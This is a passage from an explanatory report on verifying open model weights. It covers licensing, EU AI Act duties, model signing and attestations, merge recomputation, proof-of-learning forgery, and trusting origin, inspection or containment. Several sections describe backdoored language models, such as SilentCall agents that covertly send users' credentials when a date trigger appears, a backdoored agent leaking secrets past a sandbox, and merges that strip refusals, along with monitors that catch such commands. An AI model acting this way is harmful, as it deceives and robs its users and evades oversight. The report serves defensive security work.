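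US courts have faced a similar dispute over computer games. In 1992 an appeals court held that the Game Genie, a device that changed Nintendo games while they ran, did not create a derivative work. Six years later the same court held that files describing new levels for Duke Nukem 3D were infringing derivatives, although they contained none of the game's artwork. The levels amounted to new stories about the game's hero, and it is hard to say what the equivalent would be in an adapter. Meta's naming rule applies either way, because it covers any model made using Llama. Once somebody fuses an adapter into the base, the argument that the result is not a derivative becomes much weaker, since most of what they distribute is the base model.

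Merging can change every weight, as when 0.70 and 0.40 became 0.55 in the toy example at the start, but that alone is unlikely to free the hobbyist from Heron-Med's licence. Saving a photograph at lower quality also changes its numbers, and the result is still a copy. The hobbyist could better argue that too little of Heron-Med remains. Heron-Merge contains half of Heron-Med's task vector, but an equal merge of ten models would contain only a tenth, and a court would have to decide whether that is a substantial part. The university group could claim only its own contribution, because most of what Heron-Med and Heron-Merge share comes from Heron-Base.

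### Modified models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, normally whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicator of this is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original.

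If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations. It is a third of 10²⁵ for models classed as having systemic risk, a category for the most capable models.

Very few people who fine-tune models will reach the threshold. For a model of a given size, the computing power used in training is roughly proportional to the amount of training text. If the laboratory trained Heron-Base on 15 trillion tokens, the university group would need to train on more than 5 trillion to become a provider. Even Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba trained on 5.5 trillion tokens after the original 18 trillion, falls below the threshold at 31%.

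A merge requires no training, so it would never reach the one-third threshold, even if it removed most of a model's refusals, as TrojanMerge did. The Commission could still treat such a change as significant, because the threshold is only an indicator. But in its FAQ, the Commission says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it describes as exceeding the threshold.

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification. The copyright policy and the public summary of training content also cover only the new data. If the model has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the heavier duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, advises developers to keep a running total of their modifications, because several small ones might together produce a new model.

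The licence also affects these duties, because providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some of the documentation. Under the guidelines, a licence does not qualify for this exemption if it forbids commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users, so a limit like Llama's 700 million users would disqualify a model. Proportionate safety restrictions are acceptable, so some OpenRAIL licences may qualify.

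The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission can now fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A separate rule covers AI systems, the finished products in which people use models. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the European think tank CERRE, explains that anyone who modifies a system in a way that makes it high-risk may become its new provider. This rule doesn't depend on computing power. If the practice in Utrecht changed its letter-writing program to decide which emergency patients to treat first, it could become the provider of a high-risk system without training anything.

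## Signatures and attestations for model weights

Publishers write their own licence labels, model cards and base_model entries, and readers rely on the hub to know who wrote them. A digital signature lets readers check for themselves who signed the content and whether it has changed since.

A signer holds two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The signer's software computes a signature from the private key and a piece of data, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the data. The check fails if even one bit of the data changes, and nobody can feasibly compute a matching signature without the private key.

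### Signing a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a signature format made for models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. If the laboratory behind Heron-Base used it, the signing tool would work in four steps:

1. It computes a digest, for instance with SHA-256, of every file in the model's folder, including the tokenizer, configuration and chat template.
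2. It lists each file's path and digest in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest, so that one signature covers all the files.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in a small separate file, which leaves the model's own files unchanged.

To verify the model, the practice's software checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the digests and compares them with the list. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on IBM's Granite 3.2 2B. Deleting the configuration file from the signed copy makes verification fail, even though the weights are intact. Red Hat explains that the tool doesn't sign each file separately because a user could then combine validly signed files that were never meant to go together, such as this year's weights and last year's tokenizer.

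The practice still has to know whose public key it is using. Traditionally, an authority issues a certificate that links a key to a name, and the owner guards the private key for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, instead uses a new private key for each signature. The laboratory's employee logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a certificate that links the new key to that login and expires after about ten minutes. The software signs the manifest and deletes the private key.

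Sigstore records the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public log. The entry shows that the model was signed within the certificate's ten-minute lifetime, so people can still verify it years later. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents the log as a way to keep a rogue insider from releasing models in a company's name. The log can't stop the insider from signing, but the company can discover signatures it didn't authorise if someone monitors the log.

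### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who controlled a particular key or login signed these exact files. The verifier must decide beforehand which identity to expect. The account that impersonated OpenAI's Privacy Filter could also have signed its files, and a check that accepted any valid signature would have passed them.

The signer also may not be the model's maker. Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1, which Nvidia signs because it distributes the model through its own catalogue, NGC. The signature shows that Nvidia published those files, but customers still rely on Nvidia to have obtained the right ones from Meta.

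*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing a model as early as possible and again at publication, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its publication. Google, which helped develop the signing tool, bases its guarantee on the assumption that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

An attacker who controls a model's storage can misuse old signatures without forging any. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, describes how the attacker can serve an older version that the publisher signed before fixing a flaw, or a different model from the same publisher. Both pass a check of only the signer's identity, so the check should also cover the model's name and version. The attacker can also delete the signature, which works against any program that accepts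 unsigned models with a warning. Kliukovkin's proposed design does not start the model if the signature is missing or the check fails for any reason.

Hashing model weights during download adds too little time to justify skipping verification. In Kliukovkin's tests, downloading 140 GB took about 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to that time, while hashing it in a second pass added 53%.

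*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) finds that publishers commonly sign a model's weights but treat its templates and configuration files as code that users may edit, so the signature doesn't cover a poisoned template. Signing every file and checking the signatures when the model runs would prevent the attack. A signature on Heron-GGUF would cover its template because the template is inside the file, but if the conversion account had written a poisoned template, the signature would cover that too.

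### Who signs

Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in NGC since March 2025, and its *Model Signature Verification* gives customers the commands to check the signatures. IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore, but IBM's *Signature verification* still calls this experimental.

Google tried a different arrangement on Kaggle, its own hub. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which the hub signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, so publishers don't have to do anything. The details describe an experiment, although the case study introduces it as an integration with a major hub, so it isn't evidence that Kaggle's models are generally signed.

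This design is convenient, but it relies on the hub to confirm its users' identities. If an intruder controlled the hub's login system, users could no longer use the signatures to check the hub. If account names could be reused and a certificate identified the university group only as "UniMed", a stranger who later registered that name could also obtain valid certificates for it. To prevent this, the hub would have to give each account a permanent number and put it in the certificate. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, had a similar weakness because its publishing permissions depended on a repository's name instead of its permanent number.

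Hugging Face users can sign commits with their own keys, but few did in 2023. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 repositories that year, or 0.21%, and only two verified organisations had a repository with any. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the hub's own display to tell whether a signature was valid, which removes much of the point of signing. The 2023 figures predate OMS, and the share of models with an OMS signature may be higher or lower.

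Few users would notice a missing signature. Kliukovkin writes that publishers have begun to sign models but that checking them during deployment to a server is still manual. Software registries are further ahead. According to Nesbitt, npm has created signed build records by default since July 2025 for packages that developers publish directly from an automated build service.

### Attestations

An attestation is a signed statement about how somebody made a file or what they checked about it. In the in-toto format, which OMS also uses for its manifest, the statement identifies a file by its digest and makes a claim about it. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim. An integrity claim gives a model's digest, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim covers anything else, such as a benchmark score.

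Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an OpenSSF project, defines what a provenance claim for ordinary software should contain. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists these contents as the builder's identity, the instructions, the parameters, the environment and the digests of the inputs. For Heron-Merge, the record would list the machine or service that ran the merge, the merging program and its version, the coefficients of 0.5, and the digests of Heron-Base, Heron-Med and Heron-Dutch.

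SLSA's levels describe how hard a provenance record is to falsify, not whether the developer meant well. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At level 3, the service must also isolate jobs from one another and prevent them from accessing its signing key. A user at level 2 still has to trust each developer who can influence a build, whereas at level 3 that trust shifts to the platform (SLSA, 2026).

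#### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials, or AI-BOM, lists a model's parent models, datasets, software and licences in a machine-readable format, usually CycloneDX or SPDX. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a server cluster that rejected a model with a valid signature because its AI-BOM listed a licence that wasn't allowed. Such a check would help the practice if Heron-GGUF's AI-BOM listed Heron-Med and its ban on commercial use.

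An AI-BOM includes only the components its author lists. The conversion account left Letter-LoRA off the model card and could also leave it off an AI-BOM. A signature on the AI-BOM would prove who was responsible for the omission, but it would not reveal that a component was missing.

#### Choosing whose claims to trust

CoSAI leaves the choice of trusted sources to the consumer. The practice would first decide which identities it trusts for which claims, then check the signatures before accepting the statements. It might trust the laboratory about Heron-Base's training data and a hospital's testing group about medical accuracy, and ignore the hobbyist's own test scores. It could add its own rules, such as refusing all pickle files. If a source makes a false claim, the practice stops trusting its later claims too.

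This avoids having one authority over all models, which nobody could run for a hub with millions of repositories. But it depends on somebody discovering the false claim. A benchmark score is easy to check, but if the hobbyist falsely claims to have trained Heron-Dutch on clean text, the practice may never find out.

#### An IETF draft

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes linking attestations into a chain that runs from the training data through the weights and any quantized copy to each answer the model gives. Each attestation would include the digest of the previous one. The proposal has little standing because it is a draft that one person submitted on 31 March 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Such drafts count only as work in progress and last at most six months. This one expired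 on 2 October under its own terms.

Under the proposal, the trainer would hash every training document and combine the hashes into a single number, called a Merkle root. The trainer could later prove that a particular document was in the collection without revealing the others. The practice would rather know that the collection contained no painkiller examples, which this kind of proof doesn't show. A signed root also doesn't prove that the trainer used that collection.

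For quantized models, the draft suggests recording the rounding error in each layer and rejecting copies with unusually large errors. This might catch crude tampering, but it would probably miss the attacks of Egashira and colleagues, which keep every weight within its normal rounding range, so the dangerous copy would have ordinary rounding errors.

### Recomputing a merge

The practice can verify how Heron-Merge was made without trusting anyone's statement. It can download the three parent models, check their digests, run the hobbyist's recipe and compare the result with the published file. The calculation takes about six operations per weight, or 48 billion in total, and a desktop computer would spend most of the time reading the 48 GB of parent models from disk. SLSA describes the same idea for software, where independent rebuilders compile a program from its source and compare their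 copy with the official one.

If the digests match, the published merge contains exactly what the recipe produces, whoever uploaded it. The hobbyist's missing signature no longer matters, and the practice can use its own copy. If the digests don't match, the uploader may still have followed the recipe, because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Going from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 at both steps and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

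A merge of several models adds many such numbers, and one different weight among 8 billion changes the digest. A new version of the merging program might add the task vectors in another order or keep more digits in intermediate steps. It might also write the tensors in a different order or put its version number in the header, which would change the file even if every weight were the same. The recipe therefore has to include the coefficients, the order of the models, the precision of the intermediate steps and the exact software versions. For a method with random steps, such as DARE, it also has to include the random seed.

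Experience suggests that an exact match is realistic for simple merges. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes a model with 35 billion weights, reports averaging two parents at 32-bit precision, converting the result back to the parents' format, and recomputing a sample of the tensors separately. The check required the stored and recomputed values to agree exactly. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports that merges on a CPU are exactly reproducible, although evaluations of the merged models on a GPU are not.

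More elaborate merging methods are harder to reproduce. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) breaks each task vector into patterns before combining them. Reordering the tasks shifted the combined weight change by almost 0.2%, and the paper recommends comparing accuracy instead of weights when reproducing the work. That is reasonable for research but not for security, because a backdoored merge can be as accurate as a clean one.

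The practice could instead accept any merge whose weights all match its own to within rounding error. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many models use, neighbouring values are 0.4% to 0.8% apart. An attacker might spread a harmful change over billions of weights while keeping each weight within that margin, so an exact match is much better evidence. The hobbyist could make an exact match possible by publishing the complete software environment along with the recipe.

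A fingerprint can offer weaker evidence when exact recomputation fails. *modelDNA* (2026) recovered the correct proportions of a published DARE merge from samples of its weights. Its software did not certify the merge, however, because two of the parent models were nearly identical and DARE's random changes were about as large as the task vectors.

The practice can check Heron-GGUF in much the same way, by fusing the adapter and quantizing the result with the same version of llama.cpp. It should compare the tensors separately from the rest of the file, so that an edited chat template shows up only as a difference in the template. If it quantized Heron-Merge alone, the mismatch would reveal the undeclared adapter, just as subtracting the weights would.

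Recomputation copies every flaw in the parents. If Heron-Dutch contains the painkiller backdoor, the practice will reproduce its contribution bit for bit.

### Checking how somebody trained a model

Nobody could check Heron-Base by training it again. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token, so 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens need 7.2 × 10²³ operations. A graphics card that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 57 years, and the resulting weights still wouldn't match exactly because of differences in rounding. Fine-tuning takes much less computation. If the hobbyist trained Heron-Dutch on 100 million tokens, one card with enough memory could repeat the fine-tuning in under four hours, but the weights again wouldn't match exactly.

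#### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The processor then signs a statement about which program it ran, using a key the manufacturer built in. If the training program hashes its data and the finished weights, the statement can link the program, data and weights without anyone repeating the training.

Atlas, a research system that Kliukovkin mentions, combines such hardware with public logs to cover a model's whole life cycle. Kliukovkin's own design only checks signatures when a server downloads a model, which is much narrower but requires no new equipment. Sharif's draft includes a field for a hardware statement, with Nvidia's H100 as its example, but the statement is about the machine that runs the finished model.

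Anyone who relies on a chip's attestation about a training run has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and somebody has to read the training program to see what it does.

#### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) has the trainer keep a record of the run. It contains copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints, together with the data and settings used between them. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next and compares the result W′ with the recorded weights W:

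‖W′ − W‖ ≤ ε

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights. The tolerance ε allows for differences in rounding, but it also lets a forger pass the check with inexact steps. Suppose a model has a single weight, which went from 0.10 to 0.30 to 0.50 during training. A forger who has the final model can invent a path from 0.20 to 0.35 to 0.50, then look for data that reproduces those steps to within ε.

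*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) calls this a reverse-direction attack, because the forger invents the path first and the data afterwards. In a forward-direction attack, the forger invents the data and training method, then runs the method on the data to get a path. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) gives examples of records that pass verification even though they contain at least one step that honest training couldn't have produced.

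*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) assumes that the forger knows the architecture, weights and settings, and can use and modify the training data. On a hub, the architecture and weights are public, so data is the main thing an outsider might lack, while a dishonest trainer already has everything needed. The hobbyist could try to forge a record in which Heron-Dutch was never trained on the painkiller examples. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that a successful forgery would give one model two valid records, one of which includes a training example that is missing from the other.

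*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) combines several checks to make forgery harder, such as looking for odd jumps in the model's error rate and in the size of its weight changes. Together they counter all the forgery methods published by then, though a new one might get past them. The verifier can settle doubts by repeating part of the training, but the computing required makes this practical for only a few parts of the record.

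*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that trainers commit to their data and settings before training begins, for instance by publishing a digest of them. This would prevent them from inventing a convenient history for a finished model. Committing in advance is difficult for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its training data along the way, and it can't help with models already on a hub.

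#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that they carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. The university group could use one to prove, without publishing any patient records, that it trained Heron-Med by the method it describes. Producing the proof takes far more computation than the training itself, but checking it is quick.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, report that Kaizen, an earlier system, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. A run with thousands of steps would take weeks. Proving only the training of a LoRA adapter is cheaper, because most of the weights don't change. *VeriLoRA* (2025) hides the base model's weights, the adapter and the training data from the verifier. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) gives times for a similar method:

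| System | What it proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One LoRA training step | Language model, rank 8 | 16.8 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One LoRA training step | Language model, rank 16 | 31.2 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's test result | 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 seconds |
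| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's test result | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

At 31.2 seconds a step, proving 500 steps of training for Letter-LoRA would take a little over four hours, which a determined hobbyist could manage. Proving 10,000 steps would take just over three and a half days. The final proof is 4.1 MB, and a laptop can check it in 0.18 seconds.

In zkLLMPoT, the developer commits to the weights, an auditor chooses test questions, and the developer proves the model's score on them. This doesn't prove how the model was trained, although the paper's title includes "proof of training". The reported times cover only the main operations, so a complete proof would take longer.

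A proof of a test result is useful when a company keeps its weights secret. The practice has Heron-GGUF on its own disk and can run any test itself, so a proof would add little. Liang and colleagues also do the proof on a copy with weights rounded to integers, and rounding can change what a model does.

As with the tool that PoisonGPT's makers were building, a model trained on poisoned data would pass even a perfect proof of training.

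### Signed malware

Attackers have published malware with genuine attestations. In December 2024 they compromised Ultralytics, which makes popular image-recognition models. The first malicious releases of its software came from the project's own build process and had valid attestations. The attackers published a later batch with a stolen upload password, and those releases had no attestations. Nesbitt notes that this difference helped investigators tell the two groups apart, so the attestations were useful even though they hadn't prevented the attack.

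In a larger case on 11 May 2026, attackers got their own code into the build process of TanStack, a collection of JavaScript packages, and took its signing login from the build machine's memory. They published 84 malicious packages with attestations that correctly named TanStack's repository and build process. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

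According to SLSA, the build platform met only level 2, and the isolation required at level 3 would have blocked this attack. The project is defending its own standard, but the explanation fits the facts, since the attackers needed to plant files in storage shared by two jobs and to reach the login from inside one of them. A website that merges models for its users could have the same weakness if one customer's job can alter files that the next one uses. SLSA also notes that the build runs that published the malware had failed, so an alert for releases from failed runs could have caught it within minutes.

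### Stolen keys

Anyone who steals a publisher's private key can sign anything in the publisher's name. Short-lived keys are meant to limit the damage, because a stolen Sigstore login should be useful only briefly. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published on 3 December 2026, describes a flaw that removed this limit. Sigstore accepted a degenerate public key, for which one fixed signature is valid for every message. Combined with Sigstore's handling of timestamps, this let someone with a single stolen login sign new files indefinitely.

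Chainguard, a security company, reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers fixed their Go, Rust and Python software the same day. OpenSSF's model-signing tool uses the Python version, so people who verify models with it need the update too. OSV's *CVE-2026-54787* (2026) records an earlier, less serious flaw that let Sigstore's Go library accept signatures made with a long-lived key after the key had expired.

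Signing is still useful despite these flaws. Without signatures, an attacker needs only the password to a hub account, or control of the hub. In *Signing is for the bad days*, Nesbitt (2026) argues that a signature, unlike a saved digest, helps show whether a file was the right one to begin with. This holds as long as the attacker doesn't also control the signer's identity.

### Pseudonymous publishers

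Many people on hubs don't use their real names, and signing doesn't require them to. If Letter-LoRA's anonymous author signs every adapter with the same key, the practice can tell that they all come from one person and judge that person by their earlier adapters. An impostor who copies the author's name can't forge the signatures.

But CoSAI's remedy for a false claim is to stop trusting its source, which would hurt the laboratory badly and hardly affect someone who can open another account under a new pseudonym in minutes. A patient attacker could also publish good adapters for a year before signing a bad one. Sigstore's public log may discourage honest contributors, because its certificates can contain the signer's email address. People who want to stay anonymous can use a separate address or their own key.

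### Missing links in the chain

CoSAI's most advanced stage of adoption gives a complete signed history of a model, but the paper says that models will often have parents without the necessary attestations. Nearly every model on a hub does. If only the laboratory and the university group signed their models, the practice could trace Heron-GGUF back only to the conversion account's upload, because no signed record would connect that file to the two signed models.

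Recomputation can repair part of this:

| Component | How it was made | What the practice can check without its publisher's signature |
|---|---|---|
| Heron-Base | Training | Only how the finished model behaves |
| Heron-Med | Training | Descent from Heron-Base, but not the training data |
| Heron-Dutch | Training | Descent from Heron-Base, but not the training data |
| Heron-Merge | Arithmetic | Everything, given the parents and the recipe |
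| Letter-LoRA | Training | Only how the adapter behaves on its base |
| Heron-GGUF | Arithmetic | Everything, given Heron-Merge, Letter-LoRA and the settings |

The two arithmetic steps don't need a signature if their authors publish complete recipes. Signatures matter most for the four trained components, which nobody can recompute exactly. If Letter-LoRA's author won't sign it or describe the training letters, the practice can leave the adapter out and build its own Heron-GGUF from the rest.

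## Relying on origin, on inspection or on containment

The practice in Utrecht is relying on origin if it leaves out Letter-LoRA because the adapter's author won't vouch for it. It could instead examine the adapter for signs of a backdoor (inspection), or use it only where a backdoor could do little harm (containment). Careful users do some of each, but time and money are limited, and people disagree about which should come first.

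### Accountable makers

The case for putting origin first has three premises:

- Nobody can reliably find a well-hidden backdoor by examining or testing a model.
- A maker with a reputation to lose has good reason not to publish a harmful model, and others can hold it responsible if it does.
- A signature can show that a file came from that maker.

It follows that users should find out who made a component and refuse it if they can't. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) come close to this view in *Position*. They argue that attackers already exploit the open exchange of models, and that publishers should sign their models and prove facts about their training data. The argument above goes further, because they don't claim that inspection is useless. CoSAI calls the need to verify where models come from "paramount".

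The evidence that a backdoor can escape every examination comes from cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proved that a backdoor can stay hidden even from a tester who has the weights, but only for networks with one hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to some deep networks. The attacker hides a secret pattern in the random numbers of the first layer and trains the rest honestly. A tester with every weight and unlimited computing power could do little better than guess whether the model has a backdoor. Anyone who knows the pattern can change an input a great deal while barely changing the output.

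The proof requires a first layer that training never changes and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much. Ordinary language models don't meet these conditions, and the hidden power is very different from recommending a painkiller. Detectors have found many of the backdoors that people actually plant in language models. Someone who favors relying on origin can reply that this should not reassure users much, because they can't tell a clean model from one whose attacker was more careful than the detector's developers expected.

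More seriously, the premise about accountability conflicts with the premise about hidden backdoors, because a maker risks its reputation only if somebody discovers what it did. In both proofs, the model's own trainer plants the backdoor, and the trainer is the party that users are supposed to trust. The best reply is that discovery can come later. People whose money or passwords are stolen investigate, and a signature then connects the file to its maker and to everything else the maker signed. This works less well for a model that nudges doctors towards one brand, since the victims may never notice.

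Signatures have limits too, as the signed malware from Ultralytics and TanStack showed. According to *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), a participant at an industry meeting said that verifying that a downloaded model comes from its claimed author was an open problem. Publishers now have the tools to solve this, but a user who insisted on signatures today could use almost nothing on the hub.

### Examination of the component

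People who put inspection first point out that most publishers on a hub are strangers to their users. Letter-LoRA's anonymous author has no reputation to lose, so users learn little about its safety by asking who made it. A known maker can also be careless or have a dishonest employee. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes a backdoor that used seven neurons in one of Nvidia's agent models. The model produced the attacker's output in at least 98.8% of triggered cases and in none of the ordinary cases tested. An insider could make such a change before the company signs the model. The paper adds that inspecting the weights can reveal the change.

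Downloads across the hub are concentrated on a few publishers, whom users could get to know, but the file a person downloads is often a stranger's conversion of a famous laboratory's model.

A more serious objection is that inspection often fails. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, trained Qwen3 agents with 4 and 8 billion weights to send the user's credentials to an outsider when the system message gave the year as 2026. The agents did this in at least 99.6% of triggered requests, usually alongside the work the user had asked for, and their replies never mentioned it. The researchers then tried four ways of finding the backdoor:

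| Check | What the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and accuracy benchmarks | A clean model trained the same way, for comparison | No reliable difference |
| Comparison of weights | The same clean model, and the base | The backdoored model had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the base |
| Sampling at high temperature | The weights | The malicious command appeared in 2.1% to 4.1% of untriggered requests, and never from the clean model |
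| Reading each command before it runs | Only the agent's commands | Found every malicious command and wrongly stopped 1.73% of legitimate ones |

Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words. At a very high temperature, the hidden command sometimes appeared without its trigger. If it appeared in 2.1% of responses, a tester who sent 150 ordinary requests would have about a 96% chance of getting it at least once. The tester would still have to recognise it, and Pallakonda and colleagues knew exactly which command to look for. They tested one command, one trigger and one family of models.

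Supporters of inspection can accept all this and still want it to come first. A check can be worth running even if it misses some backdoors, and an attacker who has to get past several checks may be left with a weaker backdoor or a visibly damaged model.

### A component assumed to be hostile

Neither checking a model's origin nor inspecting it can make a user certain that a stranger's model is safe. With containment, the user therefore assumes that an attacker made the component and limits what the component can reach.

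This works because a model only produces text. It can't delete a file or send a password until another program acts on its output, and the user controls that program. Pallakonda and colleagues therefore urge people to check each command instead of trusting the model. People already treat unknown software this way. Google's security team told Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues that "models are code" (*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, 2025).

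The monitor in the SilentCall experiments has two stages. A small classifier rates each command in about four milliseconds. A language model then reads the conversation around those rated most dangerous and decides whether the user's request justifies them. For an agent that issues 400 legitimate commands a day, the classifier alone would raise about 65 false alarms, and the two stages together about seven. Fewer false alarms matter because, as the researchers note, users who start out reviewing every command tend to drift into automatic approval. The monitor's perfect detection rate is less informative, because every malicious command in the test was the same.

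Containment can't prevent harm caused by the text a model writes. If a medical practice uses a model to write letters, a sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs) would not stop a letter that recommends the wrong painkiller, because letters are the output the practice wants. The practice can only make sure that a doctor reads each one.

It is also hard to contain an agent without making it useless. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes software for confining agents on Linux, notes that agents have good reasons to contact outside services. A list of permitted addresses is necessary but not sufficient, because an attacker may be reachable through an address on the list. The paper warns against combining private data, untrusted content and outside communication. It suggests splitting a task so that the stage that reads untrusted content has no network access, and the stage with network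 access never sees that content.

That design mainly addresses malicious instructions in files and web pages. A backdoored model takes part in every stage, so its user also has to keep private data out of the stage that can communicate. The sandbox needs testing too, because Haryati and Zychlinski's backdoored agent leaked secrets from one that blocked almost all outside traffic.

### What developers do

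Many developers seem not to rely on origin, inspection or containment. Nguyen and colleagues looked for uses of the 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. They searched code on GitHub and applications hosted on Hugging Face for the models' exact names, and used `base_model` entries to find derivatives.

| Where they looked | Flagged models found | Extent of use |
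|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 | 419 derivatives |
| Hosted applications | 657 | 1,239 applications |

Protect AI's scanner flags a model when it finds something that could run code on loading, an unsafe operation while the model runs, or a suspicious change to the model's architecture. A flag doesn't prove malice. The most frequently mentioned model is one that Hugging Face made for its own software tests, and Ultralytics' YOLO11 is also on the list. A mention in code doesn't prove that anyone loaded the model either, so the numbers measure possible exposure. They may be too low, since the search misses names that a program assembles while running.

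A problem can spread from a single model. One flagged sentiment-analysis model has been downloaded more than 655,000 times and appears in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 hosted applications. Only four of its 24 fine-tuned derivatives have switched to safetensors.

To study how developers load flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues selected 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out tests. They replaced every flagged name with the same placeholder, converted each file into a graph of how values move between functions, and used a program to find patterns that recurred around the placeholder. In these patterns, developers passed the name straight to a loading function, stored it in a variable first, sent it through a function of their own, or put it inside an if-statement. The if-statements, for example, selected which model to load or checked whether a copy was already on the disk.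 None of the recurring patterns checked a hash, a signature or the model's origin.

Some projects may run checks that the search missed. It keeps only frequent patterns, so it would miss a check that appears in only a few projects. It also removes most fixed text from the graphs, and a pinned commit is usually fixed text, so code that pins its model may look the same as code that doesn't. A company could also verify files in a separate step before its program runs.

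Nguyen and colleagues also found 533 places where code could load a flagged file in a way that lets the file run commands. In 261 of them, the developer had left out or turned off an available protection. Some of those omissions are harmless with recent versions of PyTorch, but 48 calls explicitly turned on `trust_remote_code`, which is harder to excuse. None of the models in this part of the study was flagged for a backdoor, so the results don't show how people handle backdoored weights.

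Reassuring names may make developers less careful. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people who work with shared models how comfortable they would be loading one with Keras, another machine-learning library. Turning on its `safe_mode` setting raised average comfort from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. The researchers had found several ways to run code despite that setting. Thirty-nine participants also said they would feel more comfortable with a hub that scans its models. The effect of the word "safe" was large, but the sample was small and came partly from social media.

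### Who should carry the burden

Nguyen and colleagues describe a mismatch of responsibility. Libraries often make their protections optional, and developers rely on the defaults, perhaps assuming that someone else has made them safe. Hugging Face's documentation recommends pinning a commit and reading a repository's code, but the hub enforces neither.

Digregorio and colleagues reported that Keras silently ignored `safe_mode` for an older file format. Google's security team said that nobody should rely on the setting for that level of protection and declined to treat the behavior as a flaw, but the Keras developers fixed it.

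It makes sense to give each job to whoever can do it once for the most people. Library makers are usually in the best position to guard against code that runs when a model loads, because a safe default protects even people who don't know about the danger. Nguyen and colleagues found that many frameworks download models through the same few functions, so a warning about flagged models in those functions would reach developers who never visit the model's page.

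Hubs are best placed to run demanding checks. Most users can't compare a model's weights with those of a clean fine-tune, but Pallakonda and colleagues think a hub could. The hub should then report exactly what it checked. In Digregorio and colleagues' tests, Hugging Face labelled two working exploits "Safe" although none of its scanners supported their file format.

Publishers should have to describe what they trained a model on because only they know, although dishonest ones will lie. Only users can decide which files and networks the model can reach.

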